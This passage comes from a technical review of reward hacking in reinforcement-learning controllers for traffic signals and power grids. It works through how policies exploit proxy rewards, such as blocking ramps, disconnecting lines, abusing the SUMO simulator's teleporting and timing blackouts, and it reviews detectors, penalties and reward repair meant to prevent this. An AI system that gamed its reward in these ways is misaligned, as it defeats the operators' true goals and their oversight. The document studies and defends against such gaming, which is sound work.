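Total travel time, however, can get worse. If the stretch is 1,200 metres long, each of the 40 moving cars saves 10 seconds, or 400 seconds in all. Once the four stopped cars have each lost more than 100 seconds, the group's total travel time is higher than before, and it keeps growing for as long as they stay stopped.

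More generally, let b be the share of cars that are blocked, v_merge the average speed when everyone merges, and v_free the speed of the others when the ramp is blocked. Blocking raises the average speed if

(1 − b) × v_free > v_merge, or b < 1 − v_merge/v_free.

In the example, the limit is 1 − 24/30 = 20%, and four stopped cars out of 44 is only 9%. Blocking would still give the higher average with eight cars stopped (24.5), but not with nine (23.9).

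On a real ramp, more cars would keep arriving. Once ten were waiting there, with 40 on the main road, the blocked share would reach 20% and the controller would gain nothing by holding them. This limit might not show up in a simulation if the runs are short, or if the ramp has room for fewer than ten cars and the average leaves out those waiting beyond the edge of the map.

The same condition may explain why average speed worked well in Manchester. Suppose a junction has ten cars moving on the main road at any moment, and 15 cars a minute arrive on busy side roads. If the controller keeps the side roads on red, 15 of 25 cars (60%) are standing after one minute and 30 of 40 (75%) after two. The average speed soon drops below what the controller could get by dividing green time between the roads. This explanation is inferred from the arithmetic, and the Manchester study did not test it. By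 the same arithmetic, the reward could fail on a quiet side road. A single car waiting there lowers the average by only 9%, so a short-sighted controller might earn more reward by leaving it there than by stopping the ten on the main road.

### Three of the four traffic rewards did harm

Pan and colleagues tried four flawed rewards in traffic, using the merging road and a bottleneck where a motorway narrows from four lanes to two and then to one.

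| Flaw in the reward | Kind of flaw | Did the true reward fall? | Sudden change as networks grew? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too small a penalty for acceleration | Wrong weight | No | No |
| Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Wrong weight | Yes | Yes |
| Average speed in place of commute time | Different quantity | Yes | Yes |
| Speed measured only near the merge | Too narrow a scope | Yes | Yes |

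All three harmful rewards had a sudden change, so engineers would not have seen a slow decline from one network size to the next. With the reward that covers only the area near the merge, the 20% limit no longer applies if a controller can hold cars back outside that area, because those cars are not counted in the average. The study doesn't describe what its policies did in this case.

Network size is one of several things that make a policy more capable. In another test on the traffic simulation, the researchers kept the network size fixed and rounded each acceleration to the nearest multiple of a chosen step. As they made the step smaller, giving the policy finer control, the proxy reward stayed about the same but the true reward fell. Better information had a similar but weaker effect in their epidemic simulation. An owner who installs better sensors or allows finer adjustments would therefore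 need to repeat the acceptance tests, even if the logged reward looks the same.

### Correlation is a weak safeguard

A natural way to check a proxy is to measure its correlation with the true objective. Pan and colleagues measured this correlation for each network size, using 30 runs of a policy from the first 1% of training and 30 runs of the policy with the highest proxy reward. In most cases the correlation was clearly positive, even where optimising the proxy did harm. It was usually lower after training but still high. Of the cases they checked, only average speed on the merging road had a negative correlation with the true reward.

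Laidlaw and colleagues later found a positive correlation between speed and short commutes on the same road. Their result probably differs from the 2022 study's because their data came from a policy that imitates human drivers, who hardly ever stop indefinitely on a ramp, while the 2022 study used policies in training. Similarly, if a city finds that speed and journey times improved together under last year's signal plan, that relationship may not hold under a controller rewarded for speed.

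### Comparing a policy with a trusted one

People who can't often measure the true objective may still notice when a policy behaves strangely. Pan and colleagues turned this into a test. The task was to pick out the harmful policies in a collection, given a trusted policy with acceptable results but not the true reward. One of the researchers had labelled each policy acceptable or problematic by comparing its true reward with that of the other policies, and they left out unclear cases.

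The unknown policy drives for five runs of 270 steps. Every ten steps, the detectors calculate how likely each policy is to choose each possible acceleration in the current situation, and measure the distance between the two sets of probabilities. One detector averages the distances over the run. Another takes their range, the gap between the largest and smallest.

The score is the probability that a randomly chosen problematic policy looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Guessing would score 50%.

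| Task | Problematic policies | Acceptable policies | Average distance | Range of distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging, wrong weight | 7 | 3 | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging, speed measured too narrowly | 9 | 7 | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merging, speed in place of commute time | 7 | 16 | 52.7% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck, wrong weight | 9 | 3 | 88.9% | 74.1% |

(The average-distance column uses a measure called Jensen–Shannon divergence, and the range column uses Hellinger distance. With average Hellinger distance, the speed task scored 55.4%.)

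For the best-known failure, in which cars stop on the ramp, the detector based on average distance did hardly better than guessing. The detector based on the range of distances did better, perhaps because a few moments of extreme disagreement affect the range more than the average. But the range detector was the weaker one in the other three traffic tasks, so someone with a new policy and no labels would not know which detector to trust.

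The samples are also small. Seven problematic and 16 acceptable policies make 112 pairs, so the detector ordered 59 pairs correctly when it scored 52.7% and 80 when it scored 71.4%. The bottleneck score depends on just three acceptable policies. There is reason to doubt the labels too. The wrong-weight task on the merging road is presumably the one with too small a penalty for acceleration. The study lists that task as harmless, yet it counts seven of the task's ten policies as problematic. Apparently, a policy could be labelled problematic for doing worse than its neighbours.

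In a simulator, engineers can record commute times, which is easier and more reliable than comparing actions. Comparing actions is more useful for raising alarms during live operation, when journey times arrive late or cover only some drivers. Pan and colleagues also suggest adding a detector to the training objective to remove unwanted behaviour. They warn that the detector would have to be robust, because training would push the policy to evade it.

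### A penalty for unfamiliar situations

Skalse and colleagues concluded from their theorem that designers must prevent reward hacking by restricting the available policies or by limiting how far training optimises the proxy. Keeping the neural network small is a crude way to do this. It worked in the merging experiments, but the experimenters knew which sizes were safe only because they had also measured the true objective.

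Laidlaw and colleagues propose a more precise limit. The base policy against which they judge reward hacking is, on the merging road, ordinary human driving. Since the proxy's correlation with the true objective may hold only in situations that the base policy meets, they penalise a policy for spending time in unfamiliar ones. Training then maximises

J_proxy(π) − λ√χ², where χ² = Σ μ_π(x)²/μ_base(x) − 1.

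Here x is a situation paired with an action, and μ_π(x) is the share of time policy π spends on that pair, with later moments counting for less. The weight λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose a car stands on the ramp 0.1% of the time under the base policy. If a new policy raises this to 0.2%, χ² is about 0.001 and its square root is 0.03. If the new policy raises it to 10%, χ² is 9.8 and its square root is 3.1. The penalty hardly affects small changes in behaviour, but it is about a hundred times larger when the policy blocks the ramp.

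The simulator doesn't provide these shares directly, so the researchers train a second neural network to predict which of the two policies a situation came from, and use its output to estimate the ratio μ_π/μ_base.

Many systems that train chatbots instead penalise a policy for choosing different actions from the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that this penalty can't in general guarantee an improvement over the base policy, because small changes in action can add up to a very different situation. In their insulin simulation, a policy that gave slightly less insulin each time ended with blood sugar far outside the healthy range. On the merging road, the two kinds of penalty performed similarly when the researchers chose the best weight for each.

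The next table shows the median result of five training runs on the merging road with the penalty on situations and actions. The true reward is negative, so values closer to zero are better.

| Training method | True reward (thousands) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | 3.53 |
| Proxy, λ = 0.00001 | −54.35 | 2.81 |
| Proxy, λ = 0.00002 | −1.35 | 30.28 |
| Proxy, λ = 0.00004 | −1.15 | 0.06 |
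| Proxy, λ = 0.0001 | −1.38 | 0.29 |
| Proxy, λ = 0.0002 | −1.85 | 0.29 |
| Base policy (imitates human driving) | −2.28 | 0.00 |
| True objective | −0.93 | 0.11 |

Without a penalty, the trained policy did 25 times as badly as human-like driving. With the best penalty weight, the policy still received the flawed reward, but it improved on the base policy 84% as much as a policy trained on the true objective did.

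But the result depends heavily on the weight, and setting it too low is much worse than setting it too high. At a quarter of the best weight, the cars blocked the ramp again. At half the best weight, the median looks fine, but the large standard deviation means that at least one of the five runs still went badly wrong. At five times the best weight, the policy kept about a third of the possible improvement. A designer who is unsure should therefore start with a heavy penalty and lower it carefully.

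The researchers used the true reward to pick the best weight, but a designer who needs this method may not have the true reward. Their theory suggests a weight of λ = σ√(1 − r²), where σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the base policy and r is its correlation with the true objective. On the merging road, σ was 0.0002 and the best weight was a fifth of that, which would match the formula if r were about 0.98. A designer who knew nothing about r could use the full 0.0002 and accept a smaller improvement. To estimate r, a city would have to measure both the proxy and the true objective for a while under its existing plan.

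### What the penalty needs

A suitable weight λ doesn't always exist. Suppose the average speed is 22 under the base policy, 24 under the policy the owners want and 27.3 under one that blocks the ramp, and that the wanted policy's distance from the base policy, measured by √χ², is 1 and the blocking policy's is 3. The wanted policy scores higher than the base policy only if λ is below (24 − 22)/1 = 2. It scores higher than the blocking policy only if λ is above (27.3 − 24)/(3 − 1) = 1.65. Any weight between 1.65 and 2 works. If the blocking policy's distance were 2 instead of 3, λ would have to be above 3.3 and below 2, which is impossible.

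*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) ran this check in several small grid worlds, with ten training runs in each. In many cases, no weight ranked the wanted policy above both the cautious policy and the hacking one. The merging road seems easier, since several of the tested weights worked there.

The method also depends on a decent base policy. If the existing plan is poor, a heavy penalty keeps the new controller close to it, and a light one lets the controller exploit the reward. Even a good plan may lack useful options, and the penalty discourages new behavior whether it is helpful or harmful. For example, if a city's old signal plan never skips a stage, a controller that skipped the green for an empty side road would enter situations with μ_base = 0. The penalty under the formula would then be infinite, though in practice the researchers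 cap it.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, object that the penalty offers only a weak guarantee if the true objective differs from the proxy in the worst possible way. They train the policy against the least favourable objective that still has correlation r with the proxy. This also produces a penalty on unfamiliar situations, but it grows faster as the correlation weakens. With the proxy scaled to a standard deviation of 1, the weight is √(1 − r²)/r instead of √(1 − r²), which makes it 0.48 instead of 0.44 at r = 0.9, and 3.18 instead of 0.95 at r = 0.3. The new penalty also subtracts the square of the policy's average proxy reward from χ².

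Liu and colleagues report better worst-case results than with the earlier penalty in five simulated tasks, including merging, and less variation as the correlation changed. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much the designer knows about the city's actual objective. The least favourable objective may be one that no city would have, and a policy that guards against it improves the city's actual objective less.

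### Repairing the reward with feedback

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) corrects the faulty reward itself, whereas a penalty leaves it in place. The method trains a policy on the current reward and records some of its runs, along with runs of a reference policy. A person compares pairs of runs, one from each policy, and picks the better run in each pair. A neural network then learns a correction to add to the reward, and the cycle repeats with the corrected reward.

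Suppose the reviewer prefers a run with slow merging to one with a blocked ramp, although the blocked run has the higher average speed. The correction could raise the reward for slow merging or lower it for blocking. The method favours lowering it, on the assumption that most faulty rewards are too high for some unwanted behaviour. It is also designed to leave the original reward unchanged where it already matches the reviewer's preferences. The researchers found that without these two features the corrected reward tended to overvalue whatever the reference policy did.

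They tested the method on four tasks, including the merging road, and compared it with several alternatives. One was the penalty of Laidlaw and colleagues, whose settings were chosen using the true objective. Repair matched or beat every alternative in all four tasks. On the merging road, its lead was not statistically significant, and learning a new reward from comparisons did equally well after two rounds of feedback. The repaired reward held up under longer training on the merging road, but in the insulin task, much longer training eventually made the results worse again.

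The repair method can work without a good reference policy. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues replaced the reference policy with an untrained network that acted more or less at random, the results hardly changed. The method uses the reference policy only as a contrast to the policy that exploits the reward. However, the starting reward must contain some useful information. In a small grid world, the method failed to reach good results when it started from a random reward.

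They also proved that, under strong assumptions such as error-free comparisons, the final policy is at least as good as the reference policy. This guarantee is weak if the reference policy acts at random, so a city would still want to use its existing plan as the reference policy.

In these experiments, a program took the place of a human reviewer and generated the choices from the true objective, with some random errors. For the merging road, it compared 19 runs of each policy in every possible pairing, or 361 comparisons per round. At a minute each, a person would need about six hours for one round. A person may also make mistakes that the program doesn't, such as preferring a recording of fast, smooth traffic on the main road and overlooking four cars on the ramp. If the engineers can show the reviewer each driver's travel time, they could probably reward travel time directly. Feedback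 is more useful for things that people recognise but find hard to put in a formula, such as an unfair share of the waiting.

### Rewards that researchers built to fail

Pan and colleagues wrote their flawed rewards on purpose. Laidlaw and colleagues then adjusted the training settings so that policies trained without a penalty would optimise the proxy thoroughly and hack it, because they needed hacking to test a remedy. The experiments therefore can't be used to estimate how often a reward written in good faith will fail. Critics can also fairly say that anyone who watched the simulation for a minute would have noticed the parked cars.

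People do use average speed as a reward, as the Manchester study shows, and it correlates with short commutes when people drive normally. A sensible designer could have chosen it, tested it with a small neural network and found nothing wrong. The learning algorithm was not to blame either, since policies trained on the true objective did better than the human-like base policy. Parked cars are easy to notice on a single ramp, but they would be much harder to notice among several hundred junctions where the only regular report is the average speed.

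Engineers can also use the blocking condition to design tests for this failure. The tests should include a busy main road with only a few cars on the ramp or side street, run long enough for a queue to build up, and record the longest time any car stands still. Engineers should repeat the tests whenever they enlarge the network or give the controller finer control.

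## Choosing what to reward in power grid control

The owners of a power grid want above all to avoid blackouts. Blackouts are rare, so a reward based on them alone would give a controller little to learn from. Designers therefore reward things that change every few minutes, such as the spare capacity on the lines. Much of the evidence about these rewards comes from Learning to Run a Power Network, a series of contests that the French grid operator RTE started in 2019. Entrants train a controller on a simulated grid, and the organisers test it on scenarios that weren't used in training.

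### The simulated grid

Since 2020 the contests have run on RTE's simulator, Grid2Op. Every five minutes it gives the controller the state of the whole grid, including the flow on each line, the output of each generator and the demand at each point. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) lists four kinds of action a controller can take: switching lines, regrouping the connections inside substations, changing what generators produce, and charging or discharging batteries.

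Regrouping works because each substation has two busbars, the metal bars that lines, generators and customers connect to. Moving some connections to the second bar splits the substation in two and sends power along other routes. In Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues' *RL2Grid* (2025), a substation with seven connections can be arranged in 55 ways, and the largest contest grid has more than 70,000 arrangements in all. Unlike regrouping, changing a power plant's output (redispatch) or cutting wind and solar output (curtailment) means compensating someone.

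By default, the controller can change one substation and one line per step, and must then wait before changing the same equipment again. Lines disconnect after a few steps of overload, and the run ends as soon as any customer loses supply. A real operator might cut off a few customers to save the rest, but in the simulator that counts as a blackout.

### How the organisers score a controller

Serré, Boguslawski and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality*, describe the score for the 2022 contest. It combines the cost of energy lost as heat, the cost of the controller's actions, and the cost of a blackout, which is the value of all the electricity still to be delivered when the run ends. *Graph-Enhanced Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Agents for Efficient Power Grid Topological Control* (2025) adds that the blackout term has an extra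 factor β greater than 1. In outline, for a blackout after step T,

cost = Σ (price × losses + cost of actions) up to T + β × Σ (price × demand) after T.

In a hypothetical grid with a demand of 1,000 MW, a price of €50 per MWh and losses of 2%, the losses cost €168,000 over a week. With β left out, a blackout a day before the scenario ends costs €1.2 million, but one an hour before the end costs €50,000. Customers would suffer as much from either, but the formula assigns the later blackout a lower cost because less of the scenario remains.

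The organisers convert the cost into points. An immediate blackout scores −100, doing nothing scores 0, and finishing the scenario scores 80, with up to 20 more points for lower operating costs. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) reports that no entrant in the main 2020 contest won any of these 20 points. A controller that finished 15 of the 24 test scenarios could have raised its average score by up to 12.5 points by earning them, about the gap between first and second place in one of the two tracks.

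Finishing an episode is still hard. In *Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control* (2025), the trained controllers averaged between 37 and 42 points on the 2022 score. An untrained controller that simulated its possible actions and took the best one scored 38.

### What the entrants trained on

Entrants could choose their own training rewards, and the successful entrants did not use the official score. In the table, ρ is line loading and ρ_max is the highest loading on the grid.

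| Entrant | Reward in normal operation | Reward at a blackout |
|---|---|---|
| Winner, spring 2020 | Demand ÷ generation − 0.9 | −1 |
| Winner, main 2020 contest | Time survived | None |
| Second in one track, main 2020 contest | 2 − ρ_max below a loading of 0.95, otherwise 2 − 2ρ_max | −300 |
| Winner, 2022 | Falls as ρ_max rises above 0.5 and as lines disconnect | None |
| Winner, 2023 | As for second place in 2020, plus 4 for doing nothing | −10 |

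The first reward measures energy losses, since generators have to produce more than customers use when lines lose power. None of the other rewards includes losses or the cost of redispatch. That omission may be why nobody earned the last 20 points in 2020, although Marot and colleagues also wonder whether the task was too hard.

The bonus in the 2023 winner's reward is larger than anything the controller can gain by relieving a line. If the busiest line is at 1.2, which is over its safe limit, and the controller leaves it there, it receives 2 − 2.4 + 4 = 3.6. If it acts and brings the loading down to 0.8, it receives 1.2. Acting therefore earns more overall only when waiting would soon lead to a blackout or much lower rewards. The bonus may have helped, since operators also prefer not to switch equipment without need, but it rewards the controller for waiting even when a line is already overloaded.

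### Cheap ways to earn each reward

A designer can ask of every candidate reward how a controller could raise it without running the grid any better.

| Reward | Formula for one step | Cheap way to raise it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival | 1 while everyone has power | Wait until a line is nearly overloaded | Designers built this in, and survival improved |
| Survival | As above | Leave the grid in a weak state at the end of the run | Possible in principle |
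| Spare capacity | Σ (1 − min(ρ, 1)²) | Disconnect a heavily loaded line | Possible in principle |
| Highest loading | 2 − ρ_max | Let many other lines fill up to the same level | Possible in principle |
| Energy losses | Demand ÷ generation − 0.9 | Drain the batteries | Possible in principle |
| Operating cost | −(losses + redispatch) | Skip precautions, or cut wind and solar output if the formula leaves out its price | Possible in principle |
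| Any reward with no charge for switching | – | Switch constantly and wear out equipment | The top three controllers in one 2020 track switched rarely |

**Spare capacity.** The first contest used spare capacity as its official score. *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (2019) explains that the score was meant to reduce losses and slow the ageing of the lines. Several later entrants trained on the formula in the table. The formula has two weaknesses. A disconnected line scores the full 1 because it carries no current, and an overloaded line scores 0 however large the overload is.

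Suppose two identical parallel lines are each loaded to 0.8 of their limit. Together they add 2 × (1 − 0.64) = 0.72 to the reward. If the controller disconnects one, the other goes to 1.6 and adds 0, while the disconnected line adds 1. The reward rises from 0.72 to 1, but the remaining line will soon fail. A controller that looks far enough ahead would avoid this because a blackout ends all future reward.

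Most entrants closed this loophole, perhaps without noticing it, by using a fixed rule to reconnect lines and training the policy only on substations. Marchesini and colleagues give every disconnected line a fixed penalty in their standard version of the reward. Another team dealt with the second weakness by subtracting 50 times the amount by which each line exceeded its limit.

**Survival.** Even a reward for survival can go wrong. Serré and colleagues trained an example controller for entrants that received nothing until the run ended, and then received the fraction of the scenario it had survived. They set the discount factor at 0.999. In a week-long scenario of 2,016 steps, a controller that survives T steps therefore earns, as seen from the start,

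0.999^T × T ÷ 2,016.

The discounted fraction is 0.13 for a full week but 0.18 for a blackout after 1,000 steps, or about three and a half days. After that point, each step adds less to the fraction than the discount takes away, so in theory the best policy is to black out the grid in the middle of the week.

Serré and colleagues report no such behaviour. The controller's inputs describe the lines, generators and batteries, so they may not have indicated how much time had passed. Early in training, its runs were probably also too short for the problem to arise. In *Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control*, half of the runs on the 2022 contest ended within 229 steps when the controller did nothing. A reward of 1 for every step survived removes the problem, because each extra step then adds to the total at any discount factor.

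The same example controller could act only by curtailing wind and solar power or using batteries, and its reward penalized neither. It could therefore cut far more wind and solar power than the grid required without losing any reward. The official score does penalize these actions, but Serré and colleagues don't report how much energy their controller cut. They did set a fixed limit on the size of each action, because large changes tended to end the run early.

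**Constant switching.** In the 2020 track with random line failures, the top three controllers made 299, 296 and 173 substation changes over 24 scenarios, or about 7 to 12 per scenario. In more than 70% of cases they made a single change and then did nothing. The simulator's waiting times also prevent rapid switching of the same equipment. Marchesini and colleagues say that experts disagree about how often operators can safely switch a component, so a designer who wants to penalize wear has no agreed figure to use.

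A controller loses nothing by leaving the batteries empty at the end of a run, and under the energy-loss reward it would even gain by draining them. If demand is 980 MW and generators produce 1,000 MW, the reward is 0.08. If the batteries supply 50 MW of the demand, the generators need to produce only 950 MW and the reward rises to 0.13. The team that used this reward had no batteries on its grid, so the loophole wasn't available.

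Short runs increase this risk because the end is always near. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, Malik (2026) stops each run after 200 steps, which is less than 17 hours. Engineers can test for it by simulating another day after scoring stops and counting the blackouts in that day.

### Waiting until the last moment

Nearly all entrants let the policy act only when the load on the busiest line passes a threshold, and the choice of threshold had a large effect. Van der Sar and colleagues trained controllers on a grid of 14 substations and tested them on runs of about four weeks, using the same threshold in training and testing. The controllers survived an average of 45% of the time steps with a threshold of 0.8, 68% with 0.9, 87% with 0.95, and 97% with 0.99. Serré and colleagues also got their best results at 0.99, on a much larger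 grid.

These controllers did better when they acted less, mainly because many of their actions were bad, which suggests they had learned poorly. A simple program that tried every action in the simulator and chose the one with the lowest peak loading completed all the runs, using a threshold of 0.95. It took about 370 milliseconds per decision, compared with 2 milliseconds for the trained network.

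But a high threshold conflicts with the (N-1) criterion. A controller that waits until a line reaches 0.99 would ignore two parallel lines at 0.6, although losing one would overload the other. This problem doesn't show up in runs without line failures. When van der Sar and colleagues added an opponent that disconnected lines, no controller completed any run, and the program that had completed every run without the opponent survived only 9% of the steps.

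Even then, the trained controllers lasted longest with a threshold of 0.99, so lowering it would not have made them safer. They lacked a policy that could use the extra time well. A designer could reward (N-1) security directly, for example by the share of single failures that would leave every line within its limit. On the largest contest grid, which has 186 lines, checking line failures alone would take 186 extra simulations per step. The 2023 winner used a method that needed less computation. Its designers searched in advance for actions that limit the effect of a line failure and put them on the list the policy could choose from.

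### How much the choice of reward mattered

van der Sar and colleagues also compared six rewards, keeping the grid, the algorithm and the 0.95 threshold the same. They trained five controllers for each reward without line failures and five with them. The table shows the average share of time steps survived when there were no failures in the test.

| Reward | Trained without failures | Trained with failures |
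|---|---|---|
| Spare capacity | 87.3% | 57.9% |
| Spare capacity, +500 for finishing, −300 for a blackout | 89.1% | 44.9% |
| 1 for each step survived | 87.8% | 68.7% |
| Highest loading, +500 for finishing, −300 for a blackout | 86.1% | 46.1% |
| The 2022 winner's reward | 86.5% | 74.2% |
| Energy losses | 84.5% | 57.2% |

The paper concludes that the choice of reward made very little difference. The first column supports this, since the simplest reward did as well as the elaborate ones, probably because the policy acts only when a line is close to its limit, when nearly all these rewards favour the same thing. The second column fits the conclusion poorly, because its results span almost 30 percentage points. When the tests included line failures, all the controllers did so badly that the differences nearly vanished.

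The comparison also can't show whether any reward was gamed, because its main measure is survival, which leaves out energy losses, wear and (N-1) security. Two controllers that both last four weeks look equally good even if one could not have survived the loss of a single line. The researchers in the Manchester traffic study could at least score every reward on the delay that drivers cared about.

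### Voltage

Grid2Op manages voltage by itself, so the contests provide no evidence about voltage rewards. On local distribution grids, a learned controller might hold voltage steady by switching capacitors, which raise it, or by adjusting inverters, the electronics that connect solar panels and batteries to the grid. A typical aim is to keep the voltage v at every point within 5% of its intended value, written as 1. A simple penalty adds up the excess over all points:

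penalty = Σ max(0, |v − 1| − 0.05).

This sum treats many small violations like one large one. A hundred points that are each 0.001 outside the range add up to 0.1, the same as a single point with a voltage of 1.15, which could damage appliances. A controller could therefore let one street's voltage go dangerously high to bring a hundred others just inside the range. If the designer squares each excess before adding them, the single bad point adds 100 times as much to the penalty as the hundred small ones together. The controller can also easily lower the penalty by switching off solar panels at noon, when they push the voltage up, unless the reward also penalizes the lost energy.

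Reported violation rates depend on how violations are counted. Suppose a grid has 100 measuring points and one of them is always out of range. The violation rate is 1% if it is counted over all measurements, but 100% if it is the share of time steps with at least one violation. Anyone comparing two voltage controllers needs to know which rate each study used, and how far outside the range the worst reading was.

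### How heavy should a penalty be?

Most of these rewards combine a running score with a penalty, and the designer has to choose the penalty's weight. Suppose a controller minimises money spent plus w euros for every five-minute step in which a line is overloaded. Redispatch costs €2,000 and would prevent an overload lasting two steps. If w is 500, the overload adds only €1,000 to the total, so the controller lets it happen. Redispatch gives the lower total only when w is above 1,000.

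Now suppose that regrouping a substation would save €3,000, with a 1% chance of overloading a line for one step. If w is 1,500, the expected penalty is €15 and the controller goes ahead. If w is a million, the expected penalty is €10,000 and the controller does not regroup, although most operators would accept a brief overload once in a hundred times. The decision changes at w = 300,000. In this example, any weight between 1,000 and 300,000 gives sensible decisions in both cases. That wide range narrows if the same w has to cover both a harmless overload of 1% and a dangerous one of 50%, which is a reason to make the penalty grow with the size of the overload.

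A very large penalty can also make learning harder. In the comparison of six rewards, the two with a penalty of −300 and a bonus of 500 came last among the controllers trained with line failures. These controllers used more distinct substation arrangements than the others (92 and 95 on average, against 67 to 81), so excessive caution doesn't seem to be the cause. One of them was still improving when training stopped. Blackouts were frequent and the penalty was hundreds of times larger than the ordinary reward, which probably made it hard for the controllers to learn which actions helped. One contest team wrote in its slides that it limited its penalty to −10 to avoid "fear", although its code doesn't include this limit.

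Marchesini and colleagues use a reward that is a weighted sum of three terms, for survival, overloads and cost. The weights are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.3 for substation actions, and the cost weight rises to 0.6 for redispatch. They tried several combinations and kept the one that performed best. This is common practice, but weights chosen this way don't reflect how much an hour of overload matters to a grid operator. Anyone who uses this reward on a real grid would have to set the weights again.

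### Setting a limit instead of a weight

A constrained formulation spares the designer from choosing w. The designer states how much violation is acceptable, and training looks for the policy that does best within that limit:

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ τ.

Here J_R is the expected total reward, J_C is the expected total of a separate violation count, and τ is the limit on J_C. The usual method, which Satheesh and Powell applied to red times, is to maximise J_R − λ(J_C − τ). During training, the penalty weight λ rises while J_C is above τ and falls towards zero while J_C is below it.

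Marchesini and colleagues built two such limits into their grid tasks. One restricts the number of steps in which customers lose power or part of the grid is cut off, and the other restricts the number of lines that are overloaded or have disconnected because of overload. They tested constrained versions of a standard algorithm on the smallest grid. The unconstrained version had kept the grid running for 74% of the time, but the constrained ones did poorly at keeping it running and exceeded the overload limit by even more. The researchers suspect that the constrained task was too hard to learn. If violations never fall below the limit, λ keeps growing, and the controller ends up with the same problem as under a huge fixed penalty.

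A violation count can also be gamed. The overload count treats a line at 1.01 and a line at 1.9 alike, so a controller can lower it by moving the excess from two lines onto one. The count also stops when the run ends, so an early blackout can keep it within the limit. With a limit of 10, a controller that causes one overload a day would break the limit over four weeks but meet it if the grid blacked out on the tenth day. The benchmark applies its two limits in separate tasks, so in the overload task only the ordinary reward discourages an early blackout. Nothing in the results suggests that the controllers found either trick. A designer can prevent the second by applying both limits at once, or by counting every step after a blackout as a violation.

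The deeper difficulty is that J_C is an average. Suppose the limit is two overloads a month, where one overload means one line overloaded for one five-minute step. Controller A causes exactly two every month. Controller B causes none in 99 months out of 100, but in the remaining month it overloads 20 lines for 50 minutes, for a total of 200. Both meet the limit because both average two a month, but B's bad month could start a widespread blackout. A limit on the average of the worst 1% of months would distinguish them, because that average is 2 for A and 200 for B.

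A limit of zero is different, because a count that can't be negative averages zero only if violations never happen. But training can only estimate the average from a finite number of runs. After 300 simulated months without a blackout, an engineer can be 95% confident only that blackouts happen in fewer than about one month in 100, and one in 100 would still mean a blackout about every eight years.

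A controller also learns very little from rare violations. Hao, Liu and Xu (2026) make this point about constrained learning in general in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*. They instead train a second network to predict how soon and how badly the current policy will break a limit, which warns the controller before a violation occurs. They tested this on emergency braking and four other control problems, none of them a power grid. Malik argues that grid designers should stop refining rewards and penalties and instead check each action in a simulator before carrying it out. With either approach, engineers can make rare failures more common in training and testing by starting many runs from a grid that is already under strain, such as a winter evening with one line out of service.

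## Training in a simulator: loopholes and mismatch with the real system

Nearly all training happens in simulators, partly because a controller needs far more practice than a real junction can give it. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control*, Kwesiga and colleagues trained a controller for a single junction on 5,000 simulated hours of traffic, which would take almost seven months on the street. The reward levelled off after about 500 hours, but even that would subject drivers to three weeks of lights set by a half-trained policy. In a simulator, engineers can also run many copies of the junction at once, replay the same morning under two controllers, and let a grid controller cause thousands of simulated blackouts.

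Training in a simulator creates two problems. A policy can earn reward through a bookkeeping rule in the simulator that has no counterpart on the street. Even without such a loophole, a policy can perform badly once deployed because real conditions differ from the simulated ones.

### What SUMO does with stuck cars

According to its documentation, SUMO treats a junction as gridlocked when the first vehicle there has stayed below 0.1 metres a second for 300 seconds by default. It then moves the vehicle to the next road on its route, which SUMO users call teleporting. If that road is full, the vehicle goes into a buffer outside the network. It passes through the buffer at the average speed of the road it is skipping, and SUMO then tries to put it back one road further on. A vehicle that reaches the end of its route this way disappears from the simulation.

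The documented rule has no exception for a car at a red light. A single-lane side road on permanent red would therefore lose about one car every five minutes, or nearly 12 an hour. If cars arrive no faster than that, the queue stays short even though the controller never gives it a green light. The log would also show no car standing at the front for more than five minutes at a time.

Teleporting could affect training with Kwesiga and colleagues' reward, which penalizes the delay of every vehicle approaching the junction, divided by 300 seconds. A car that has lost 300 seconds adds 1 to the penalty at each decision. If SUMO then teleports the car past the junction, it stops adding to the penalty, just as if the controller had given it a green light. Users can prevent this by setting a negative time limit, which switches off teleporting for gridlock.

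Vehicles can also fail to enter the simulated area. SUMO inserts a vehicle only if there is a safe gap for it, and otherwise holds it in a queue outside the map. It records this wait as departure delay, separately from "time loss", its usual measure of delay, which starts only when the vehicle enters. *Regarding vehicle delay in the virtual queues*, a thread on the Eclipse SUMO mailing list, recommends adding the two and notes that the standard trip output lists only vehicles that have arrived.

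An optional setting in SUMO discards vehicles that have waited too long to enter the network. According to a to-do note in SUMO's code documentation, the program does not report these deletions. One user on the SUMO mailing list who simulated heavily congested networks found that the results depended on this setting.

### How blocked entry lowers the measured delay

Suppose 900 cars an hour arrive on a main road and 300 on a side road, and the simulated part of the side road has room for five cars. One controller serves both roads, delaying main-road cars by 30 seconds and side-road cars by 40. With teleporting switched off, another controller keeps the side road on red for the whole hour. Main-road cars are delayed by only 5 seconds each, but five side-road cars enter and wait for almost an hour, and the other 295 never get in.

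| Average delay | Both roads served (s) | Side road blocked (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Per completed trip | 32.5 | 5 |
| Per car that entered | 32.5 | 25 |
| Per car that wanted to travel | 32.5 | 450 |

The average queue inside the map also falls, from 10.8 cars to 6.2, so a controller trained on queue length would get a higher reward by blocking the side road. The queue falls because the side road is short, which limits how many waiting cars are counted. If the road had room for 20 cars, the queue would rise to about 20 and blocking would no longer raise the reward.

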